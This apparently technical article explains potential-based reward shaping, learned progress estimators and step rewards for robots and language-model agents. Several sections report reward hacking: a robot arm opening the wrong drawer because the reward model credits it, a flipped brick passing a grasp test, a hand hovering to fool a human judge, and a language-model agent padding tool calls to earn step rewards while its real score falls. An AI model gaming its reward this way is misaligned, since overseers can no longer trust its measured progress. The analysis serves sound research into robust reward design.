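Even a constant potential, which gives no guidance, can change the best policy. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) check the theorem on a task with three states in a row. Two moves forward earn a reward of 1 and end the episode, while the other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. When they gave every state, including the last, a potential of 1, the best policy did not change. A potential of −3 in every state would change it. With γ at 0.9, finishing would be worth 1.47, but going forward and back forever would be worth 2.53, because an agent that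 never finishes never receives the −3 at the end.

### The discount factor has to be in the formula

A designer may be tempted to leave out γ and pay for plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

which is the safe term plus a small closeness reward. Suppose the potential is the cell number, with zero at the goal, and γ is 0.99. A robot in cell 9 of the original corridor loses 9 points of potential by stepping into the goal and gains the final reward, R. With γ in the formula, standing still loses 0.09 a step, or 9 in total if it continues for ever, so any positive R makes finishing worthwhile. Without γ, standing still is free, and the robot should finish only if R is above 9.

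The γ in the formula must also equal the discount factor the agent learns with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) specify in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

Some designers break this condition deliberately. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They found that discounting the potential could make learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept it at 0.99 everywhere else. One difficulty is that discounting can make the reward for a small improvement negative. If a step raises the potential from 0.900 to 0.905, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. Their robot acted 100 times a second, so most improvements per step would have been small.

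Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up strict policy invariance. It adds a closeness reward at 1% of the potential's strength, so the incentive to change behaviour may be weak. But 1% per step can add up over a long episode, as the robot in cell 9 shows.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, but many designers update it while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko show that this is safe if the formula uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

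F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The pairs then cancel as before. Suppose instead that an agent arrives in a state when its potential is 5, and the designer lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves. If the next step subtracts 3, the agent keeps 2 points that it should have given back.

Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge. They tested agents with random potentials that never stopped changing, to show that an agent can still converge to an optimal policy.

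When the potential also depends on the action, the learned values shift by a different amount for each action, so an agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that a published method for turning an expert's advice into a changing potential got this correction wrong. The published argument was that the agent had nothing to add back if the potential started at zero, but the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one.

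To show the consequences, Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four squares and advice that pointed away from the goal. Agents using the published method never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration, but agents using the corrected method found it. When the advice was good, though, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They recommend leaving the reward alone and biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, with a bias that fades to zero during training. This sped up learning in a larger grid and a pole-balancing task when the advice was good.

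Hounwanou and colleagues' method has a related problem. They propose having a language model list subgoals for the agent, score its progress on the current one from 0 to 1, and use that score as the potential. At each step, their algorithm uses the same subgoal for both terms of the formula, then moves on to the next subgoal if the agent has completed the current one. The agent earns reward as its score on a subgoal rises from 0 to 1. The next step starts from a score of 0 on the new subgoal, so the agent never loses that point. In effect, it receives an arrival bonus for each subgoal, and a route with more subgoals earns more reward. They claim in their proof that the rule for switching subgoals doesn't affect the result, but the terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same.

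One fix is to use the new subgoal in the γΦ(s′) term. On its own, this would penalize the agent for completing a subgoal, because the score would drop from 1 to 0. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score, as in the flag grid, removes the drop.

### A starting guess, not a faster algorithm

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how long an agent will take to find one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarifies this by comparing two agents that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state and corrects one entry after every step. One agent receives potential-based shaping. The other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experience, the two agents make exactly the same corrections.

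In the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and minus the distance as the potential, both agents might begin by moving from cell 3 to cell 4. The shaped agent's table starts at zero, and it receives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−6) + 7 = 1.6. The other agent receives no reward, but its table starts with estimated returns of −7 for cell 3 and −6 for cell 4. Discounted by one step, the −6 becomes 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4, so the estimate for cell 3 was 1.6 too low. Both agents raise their estimates in proportion to the same 1.6, and the proof repeats this comparison for every later step.

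The two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action in a state. The agents therefore also act alike, provided they choose by comparing actions with one another, as nearly all common methods do. (The equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because a starting value can't reflect later changes.)

So for this kind of learner, a potential is a guess about future reward, and a better guess helps more. The ideal guess is the true optimal value of each state. In the corridor with a final reward of 1, that value is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, in cell 3. With this potential, every step towards the goal gives a reward of 0 and every step away gives an immediate negative reward, such as −0.10 for moving from cell 3 to cell 2, so the robot no longer has to look more than one step ahead.

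The agent has to unlearn a poor guess, which can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. It grows only polynomially if they are too high and actions have predictable results, because the actions the agent tries keep turning out worse than estimated, so it moves on to new ones.

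Waypoints can provide a reasonable estimate of state values with little computation. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) first calculate values for a handful of subgoals, then use them to estimate the values of nearby states. These estimates become the potential. In a grid of four rooms, with the doorways and the goal as subgoals, agents using this potential learned the best route much sooner than agents without it. The agents with the potential took fewer steps even in the first few episodes, although they started with pretrained models of how to get from place to place. Lo and colleagues also found that very badly placed subgoals could make performance worse.

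Shaping has two other limits. Devlin and Kudenko explain that when several agents learn together, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Shaping also preserves the best policy for the task reward even when that reward is wrong. In the boat race, stepping on and off an arrow would still earn as much as driving laps, whatever potential the designer added.

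### Easier tuning for a running robot

Jeon and colleagues' experiments with a humanoid show how much of the theory carries over to a complicated robot. Their basic version rewarded the robot for following speed and turning commands and penalised jerky movement, high forces and falls. They compared it with two versions that also rewarded an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres and a regular leg posture. One added these three terms directly to the reward at every step, and the other used them as potentials. None of the terms is a waypoint, but the direct version has the form of a closeness reward.

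They trained each version ten times and scored all of them on the basic reward.

| | Basic reward only | Paid directly | Used as potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | middle | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Variance between runs | 2.03 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| Average body height | not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

The potentials sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that designers didn't have to choose the weights so carefully. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its usual value, the results changed much less with potentials than with direct rewards. When a posture term was rewarded directly and weighted heavily, the robot focused on it at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright interfered the most, since a running body leans and sways.

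For example, the robot with direct rewards ran at almost exactly the body height its designers had picked by hand, while the robot with potentials settled about 4 centimetres higher.

Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward, which probably helped them avoid falling early in training but caused trouble in fast turns. Both sets of extra terms corrected this. The potentials could hardly change which gait was best, so the inward gait was probably a local optimum that they helped the robot avoid. Designers hope shaping will help in this way, but robots trained with the direct version also ran well and followed the commanded speed most closely.

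### Potentials from language and vision models

Writing a good potential by hand takes knowledge of the task, so researchers have begun to get potentials from general-purpose AI models. These models make mistakes, but under the theorem a mistaken potential doesn't change which policy is best.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use models that interpret both images and text. During training, they show the model pairs of images of a robot arm at work, with a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to achieving it. A separate network learns a score from these answers. They scale the score to between 0 and 0.9 and use it as the potential, which they set to zero at the end of an episode. The task gives a reward of 1 for each step with the object in its goal position, so capping the potential at 0.9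 keeps the reward for reaching the goal positive. When the network changes, they recalculate the extra rewards for all stored experience so that old and new steps use the same potential.

They also tested the more obvious method, adding the learned score directly to the task reward. In the five tasks below, agents learned faster with the potential than with the task reward alone. The table shows how often the model's comparisons were right and what happened when the score was added directly. Always picking the same image would be right 49.5% of the time.

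| Task | Correct comparisons | Score paid directly |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75% | helped about as much as the potential |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59% | interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | helped about as much as the potential |

The direct reward worked with the least accurate comparisons in the table and failed with some of the more accurate ones, so a designer could not have used accuracy to decide whether the direct reward was safe. In two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the comparisons were no better than chance, but potential-based shaping still helped slightly.

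Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. The comparisons began to clearly speed up learning at 60% accuracy. When every comparison was wrong, the agents learned more slowly at first than agents with no shaping, but they still learned to open the door and ended up ahead. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping with any potential, even a wrong one, may make an agent explore more efficiently. If so, some of the benefit in their other tests may not come from the accuracy of the model's comparisons.

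In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the language model GPT-4o write the potential as code. GPT-4o splits a robot task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it. Its code then works out from the robot's state which subtask the robot is on and how much of the whole task is complete. The robot's reward uses this progress estimate as a potential and adds a bonus for success. The robot also gets a description of its current subtask as an input, which solves the problem of hidden counts.

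On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the method succeeded nearly every time, while the alternatives stayed below 15%. The subtask descriptions helped, since agents learned more slowly without them. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that kept the descriptions and used the progress estimate itself as the reward at every step. Its success rate rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, as expected with a positive closeness reward.

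Hounwanou and colleagues' experiments add little evidence about learning speed. Scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they turned shaping off in their only training test and checked it only on the three-state task.

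## Distances and waypoint tests that measure the wrong thing

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the potential is badly wrong, but a wrong potential can still keep an agent from finding that policy. Waypoint rewards depend on measuring either a distance or whether the agent has passed a test. If the measurement is wrong, the agent can score well without making useful progress.

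### A wall between the robot and the goal

Suppose the robot is back in the U-shaped corridor, with the goal two cell-widths away through a wall. The robot gets a single reward based on where its episode ends. The reward is 1 in cell 10, and anywhere else it is minus the straight-line distance to cell 10.

Reaching cell 10 is still the best result, because every other cell gives a negative reward. But the reward falls from −2 in cell 0 to −2.2 in cell 1 and −4.5 in cell 4, and it does not rise above −2 until the robot reaches cell 9.

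A learning algorithm can only compare the episodes it has sampled, which may not include the best possible result. If episodes last at most 12 steps, a robot that tosses a coin for each move reaches cell 10 in one episode out of 256. In nearly all the others, the robot scores best by ending in cell 0, so training makes it go left more often. Once it goes right only 30% of the time, it reaches cell 10 in about one episode out of 41,500. With so few of these episodes to learn from, the robot settles in cell 0, a local optimum.

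Trott and colleagues showed this on a warped circular track. Their agent moved five times and then received a reward based on its straight-line distance from the goal. One point on the track was closer to the goal than the points around it, and the agent learned to stop there.

### Using a failed attempt as a place to avoid

On the track, Trott and colleagues could see where the agent was getting stuck, so they marked that point as an *anti-goal*, ḡ. Away from the goal, g, the reward for ending in state s became

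min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

where d is the straight-line distance. The agent now lost less reward if it ended far from the anti-goal, and it quickly learned to reach the goal. The table shows what the same change does in the U-shaped corridor, with cell 0 as the anti-goal.

| Episode ends in | Plain distance reward | With cell 0 as anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Cell 1 | −2.24 | −1.24 |
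| Cell 2 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| Cell 3 | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| Cell 4 | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| Cell 5 | −4.12 | 0 |
| Cells 6 to 9 | −4 to −1 | 0 |
| Cell 10 | 1 | 1 |

Every step towards cell 5 now raises the reward. The reward is flat from cell 5 to cell 9, so the robot has to find the rest of the way by chance, but it starts that search from halfway.

In most environments, nobody knows in advance where the agent will get stuck. Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates this from pairs of attempts:

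1. Run the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal.
2. Recalculate each attempt's reward, using the place where the other attempt ended as its anti-goal.
3. Train on the attempt that ended farther from the goal.
4. Train on the closer attempt only if it reached the goal, or if the two attempts ended within a distance ε of each other.

The last rule matters because the closer attempt is often the one that got stuck. Suppose one attempt ends in cell 0 and the other in cell 3. With cell 3 as its anti-goal, the attempt that stayed in cell 0 gets min(0, −2 + 3) = 0, more than the −0.61 for the attempt that explored. Training on both would teach the robot to stay where it is. Once both attempts reliably reach the goal, both earn 1, as they would under the original sparse reward.

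The method needs complete episodes between updates, and control over where each episode starts and what its goal is. The second requirement may not be strict, since two tests with separately drawn starting points went at least roughly as well. The designer also has to choose ε. In a maze 10 units wide, agents with a low ε explored too much and progressed slowly, while agents with a high ε got stuck as they had with plain distance. In U-shaped mazes with longer sides, fewer values of ε worked.

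Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) object in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* that adding anti-goals could create more local optima, with no guarantee of a solution. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this risk for a fixed anti-goal, which is one reason their anti-goal changes with every pair of attempts.

### Five runs in each maze

Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in two mazes. In the point maze, only one route connected any two squares. The agent received its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about the walls. It had 50 steps to reach the goal. The ant maze was a U-shaped corridor for a simulated walking robot. One controller chose a nearby target every 20 steps, and another moved the legs to reach it.

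They compared the method with plain distance and with two ways of learning from a sparse reward. Hindsight replay treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. Curiosity adds a reward for outcomes the agent failed to predict. The table shows how many of five runs found the goal.

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight replay | 1 | 3, with a low success rate |
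| Curiosity | 1 | 2 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |

When its reward was based on plain distance to the goal, the point-maze agent learned to use a corridor at the top of the maze that came close to the goal but didn't lead to it. Hindsight replay avoids this problem because it has no distance reward, but the agent learned to reach only nearby places, not the distant goal. Five runs are too few to rank hindsight replay against curiosity, though the difference between no runs succeeding and all of them succeeding is hard to attribute to luck.

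A distance reward can create a local optimum even without a wall. In another of their tasks, an agent moved around a grid of 169 pixels and switched pixels on or off to match a target picture, with the number of wrong pixels as the distance. The agent could succeed without ever increasing this distance, but switching pixels at random usually made the picture worse, so agents trained on distance quickly learned not to switch any. The same thing happened in a Minecraft building task. The building area had 363 positions and the target structures used at most 34 blocks, so a randomly placed block was wrong at least nine times out of ten. The agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, agents solved the pixel task and learned to build accurately in Minecraft.

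### When distance is no better than chance

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that some goals are easier to reach if the search ignores them. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to get out. They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the neural networks that steered the robots, starting each generation from those that had scored best.

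In one version, robots scored higher the closer they ended to the goal. In another, a robot's score was its *novelty*, the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. In a third, scores were random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Map | Distance | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
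| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, without two outer walls | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium map, the search for novelty needed 18,274 trials on average, while the search by distance needed 56,334. On the hard map, distance to the goal was no more useful than random scores. A robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

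The last row shows that the search for novelty relied on the maze being enclosed. With all the outer walls in place, robots soon ran out of new places to stop near the start, and could earn a high score only by getting further into the maze. Without two of those walls, they could end up somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and there was no statistically significant difference between rewarding novelty and rewarding distance. So these results are good evidence that straight-line distance can be a useless guide, but weaker evidence that designers should reward novelty instead.

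### Counting steps instead of metres

In the U-shaped corridor, the robot would have no difficulty if the reward were based on the number of steps left to the goal, since that number falls with every correct move. Hlynsson and Wiskott propose learning this distance from experience. They let an agent act at random, then train a neural network to predict 0.99ᵐ, where m is the number of steps until the agent reaches the goal. For a robot that walks directly, this is 0.904 in cell 0 and 0.914 in cell 1, so the first correct step raises the prediction. They use the prediction as a potential and fade it out during training. The random agent has to reach the goal sometimes, or the network has no successes to learn from.

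Other methods learn from every episode, successful or not. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes one that trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states in a simulated run. The agent's reward is minus the predicted number of steps to the goal, on a fixed scale. *ChronoSRL* (2026) builds the same kind of information into the agent's estimate of future success. On seven movement and navigation tasks, it typically matched competing methods' final performance with less than a third of their training.

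These estimates depend on whose steps they count, so two neighbouring states may look far apart if the runs contain a lot of wandering. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) uses this to some advantage by training a robot's estimate on demonstrations, so that it reflects how long the demonstrator would need from each state. States where the demonstrator would struggle look far from the goal, so the robot tends to stay where the demonstrations were competent. When something goes wrong, the range of predicted steps widens because the recovery could be quick or slow.

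### Progress estimates in unfamiliar states

A learned estimate is most reliable in states like those in its training data, but an agent in training doesn't stay in those states. It tries new behaviour and repeats whatever earns a high reward, even when the reward is high only because the estimate is wrong. This gives the agent a reason to go to states where the estimate is too high, even if there are only a few. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from images, notes that no training set can cover every situation and that the model may give falsely high estimates in situations the training set doesn't cover.

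In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well such models follow what happens. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks and marked the moments when the robot made or lost progress. They then tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models that interpret images. None reliably tracked losses of progress. The table gives four examples.

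| Evaluator | Losses it caught | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B, specialised | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B, specialised | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole sequence | 24% | 74% |

In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine evaluators in that comparison lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before.

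A common check on these models is whether their scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues point out that a score based only on elapsed time would pass this check perfectly. When they looked at attempts that went backwards or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than actual progress in most cases. This is probably because the evaluators were trained largely on successful demonstrations, in which progress increases with time.

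The problem with the wall also arises here. A robot with a poor grip may need to let go and back away before it can try again. A model that compares the current image with an image of the goal can score this as lost progress, while a model trained on elapsed time can score it as progress whether or not it helps.

### Attempts to make the estimates safer

*Robo-Dopamine* estimates progress both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The two estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, so the reward relies less on them there. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's behaviour with one successful demonstration and ignores low-confidence matches.

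Some situations are ambiguous no matter how familiar they are. In *FlowDPG*, for example, when the case is closed, the robot might or might not have opened it already. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) therefore also takes the history of the attempt into account. Robots trained with it completed 71 of 80 real-world insertions.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score the latest change instead of the robot's apparent position in the task. Their model predicts how a summary of the camera image would change over a short interval if the task were going well. It then compares the actual change with this prediction. The reward is

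a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

where a is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, and m is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. A correct move earns 1. A move in the right direction that goes twice as far as it should earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and standing still earns about −0.3. A robot that overshoots the target thus loses reward even if the final image looks close to success.

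Training the reward model on the robot's own mistakes may also help. In *SARM2* (2026), people label 50 to 100 attempts by an early version of the robot, and the developers retrain the reward model on these and half of its original data. This takes about a tenth of the resources used for the original training. But a later version of the robot may make mistakes that the early one never made.

A confidence check is also of little use when a mistake looks perfectly ordinary.

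### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of the attempt. Robometer often gave a high score for opening the upper drawer, which looks much like opening the middle one.

At the start, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and mistakenly opened the upper one in 14.1%. The table shows, in percentage points, how these rates changed under different training rewards.

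| Training reward | Middle drawer | Upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a similar model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

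A designer could easily have missed this, because the success rate also rose. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have raised much suspicion either. Given a success and a failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. In most of the failures tested, the robot achieved very little, and Robometer recognised those easily. When the failure involved a wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

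Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. Ideally, such training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Suppose the robot initially opens the right drawer in 17% of attempts, the wrong one in 14% and neither in 69%, and the model gives these outcomes rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the frequencies become 33%, 27% and 40%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores higher than the many attempts that open neither, even though it doesn't score higher than opening the right one.

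They tested this reasoning on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a particular cube and leave a decoy alone. Before training, they predicted that it would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. This supports the explanation more strongly than a formula fitted afterwards would have.

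For the corrected images in the last row of the table, they redrew each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. The upper drawer then looked untouched, so opening it no longer earned credit.

### A flipped brick and a moved table

Simple hand-written tests can fail in much the same way. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) reports the original experiment behind the flipped Lego brick. A simulated arm had to pick up one brick and stack it on another. It received a reward of 1 for stacking and smaller rewards along the way, including 0.25 for grasping the brick. The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the researchers assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

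In one version, the test measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues say was on the bottom face. The arm raised that point by turning the brick over. The published grasping reward is a fixed amount given above a threshold, although their description can suggest that it grew with height. Once the brick was upside down, lifting it further earned no more reward.

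Stacking would still have earned more. Agents that stacked reliably had returns above 100 in episodes of 150 steps, so the rewards must have been given at every step. An arm that flipped the brick on step 20 and received 0.25 per step from then on would earn about 33 by the end, while one that finished stacking on step 50 would earn about 100. If the faulty version used the same amounts, flipping was a local optimum as well as a loophole, and the arm might have learned to stack with better exploration.

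Popov and colleagues had two other problems with the grasping reward. Some agents learned to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others kept hold of it because letting go would have lost them the grasping reward before they earned the stacking reward.

In another well-known case, a robot arm was supposed to push a block across a table to a target position, and moved the table instead. The story is more an anecdote than a documented experiment, but FetchPush, a standard version of the task, shows how it could happen. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the goal in FetchPush is a set of three coordinates for the block. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the default reward for its robot tasks as −1 until the goal is reached, within some tolerance, and 0 afterwards. This reward doesn't depend on how the block got there, so if the table can slide,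 the arm can reach the goal by moving the table with the block on it.

Flipping the brick passed a faulty test for a waypoint, whereas moving the table would pass the test for the task itself. Potential-based shaping would take back the reward for flipping the brick, but not the reward for moving the table.

### Does adding conditions ever end?

For the grasp, a designer could also require that the brick isn't touching the table and that both sides of the gripper are touching the brick. Flipping the brick over would then earn nothing. For the finished stack, Krakovna and colleagues suggest checking that the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. They add that designers can easily miss one of these criteria.

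Every condition also makes the waypoint harder to reach by accident. If a random movement has a 10% chance of meeting each of three independent conditions, it has only a 0.1% chance of meeting all three. A designer who keeps adding conditions eventually gets back to a sparse reward, which is the problem the waypoint was meant to solve.

It helps to look for kinds of mistakes instead of individual ones. Liang and colleagues test for four:

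- the robot makes the right movement but it has no effect
- it uses the wrong object or destination
- it achieves something and then loses it
- the camera can't see the result

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that a human judge thought it was grasping the object. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the evaluators had no way to report that they couldn't see enough. Most of those asked to compare two images reported progress even when neither image showed the task.

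But the moved table doesn't fit any of the four kinds, since the right block ends up in the right place and stays there. Luo and colleagues' correction wouldn't catch it, because the redrawn image, with the table back in its original place, would still show the block at its target. A better fix is to measure the block's position relative to the table, so that moving them together doesn't change the measurement.

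Some requirements never appear in the instruction. *Position* (2026), a paper on why reward models need examples of bad behaviour, describes a robot that knocks over a bowl while moving an object. A rule against knocking over bowls would not cover other mistakes, such as spilling a drink. The paper instead compares reward models with people's rankings of whole attempts, since people can object to a mistake that nobody listed in advance.

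The list of conditions for the whole task may therefore never be complete. A waypoint test can be less complete, as long as the agent gains nothing by stopping there and can still reach the goal. Popov and colleagues also trained agents without waypoint tests. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with most of the task done. With only the final reward for stacking, every agent learned the full task within a million steps, whereas agents given the same reward but started from the normal position had learned nothing.

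## Progress rewards for language-model agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that read files, run commands and click through websites, often for dozens of turns before handing in a result. A turn is one reply from the model, which may contain several commands. Designers measure how much of the task such an agent has done, since it has no position to measure. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, they can count the failing tests that now pass, or the relevant files the agent has opened. If the task is to place an order on a website, they can count completed subgoals, such as finding the product and filling in the address. Where nothing is easy to count, they can ask a second language model, the judge, to rate each turn.

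Tests, files and subgoals show the state of the work, so a designer can reward progress on them and subtract that reward if the agent reverses the progress. A judge's rating applies to a single turn, so an agent that later undoes what it did in that turn keeps the rating and loses reward only if the judge also marks down the undoing.

A model that rates individual steps is called a *process reward model*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces large-scale process reward models to mathematics, where people labelled each step of a solution by hand. It also notes that designers usually set the discount factor γ to 1 for language models, because every episode is finite. At that setting, discounting does nothing to discourage loops.

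### Rewarding only the outcome

Some researchers reward only the finished result, which leaves no progress rewards for an agent to exploit. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) cite two arguments for this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that GRPO, the training method from the language-model boat race, already contains a hidden step reward under mild assumptions. If some runs in a group share their opening steps, GRPO credits those steps according to how well those runs turned out. Pu and colleagues (2026) argued that outcome rewards can be enough even on long tasks, provided the agent explores widely.

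When every run in a group fails, all the runs score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of p and G runs per group, this happens in a share (1 − p)ᴳ of groups. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that with groups of eight, 66% of groups are wasted at a success rate of 5%, and 92% at 1%. Larger groups are wasted less often but take more compute. With the 24 runs per task that they used in training, the figures would be 29% and 79%. On their own tasks, an untrained model with 27 billion parameters succeeded about 3% of the time.

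Wider exploration makes a first success more likely. But an outcome reward still gives every turn in a successful run the same credit, including the turns that were mistakes. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, suspect that this can spoil training. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software tasks with outcome rewards alone, it improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to near its starting level by step 20. With added step rewards, it improved for all 30 training steps. The comparison uses only two training curves, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

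### A step reward that rose while the score fell

Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. The agent had to choose the shots for a stretch of trailer, put given shots in order, trim them to length (a rough cut), or add dialogue, music and transitions (a fine cut). They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 of the tasks and tested it four times on each of the other 81, which came from six films not used in training.

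The outcome score runs from 0 to 1. For choosing and ordering shots, a program compares the answer with the real trailer. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies more than half of the score for rough cuts and all of it for fine cuts. The step reward came from a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated every turn three times. Useful new information or a real improvement to the edit earned +1, routine file handling earned 0, and a mistake or persistent repetition earned −1. Training then gave each turn a weight of

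outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

An *advantage* is how many standard deviations a reward is above its group's average. The outcome advantage compares whole runs of the same task, and the step advantage compares turns with the same turn number across those runs. λ stayed at 0.5 in one version and fell from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30 in another.

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs that hit a limit |
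|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step reward, λ fixed | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step reward, λ cut to 0 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the step reward rose throughout training, but the outcome score fell after update 30. By the end, the agent was making 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. It often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or context, without giving an answer. Its score for choosing shots ended below the untrained model's and barely above the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

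The rating rules could lead to this. Suppose that on turn 30 six of the eight runs look at a new frame and earn +1, while the other two write out their answer, which the judge treats as routine and rates 0. The step advantage is then about +0.54 for looking and −1.62 for writing. With λ at 0.5, writing the answer lowers that turn's advantage by 0.81, nearly as much as a run gains by scoring a full standard deviation above its group. The judge penalised repetition only when the agent ran the identical command three turns in a row and got the same output, so an agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time would avoid the penalty.

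Cutting λ to zero removed this pressure. At update u, λ was 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³, so it had fallen to about 0.06 by update 25. The agent kept some of the habits it had learned from the step reward. It looked at 130 images per run, compared with 84 after outcome-only training, but it usually finished. Iwata and colleagues also removed the arrival bonus partway through training, once their robot had learned to swing.

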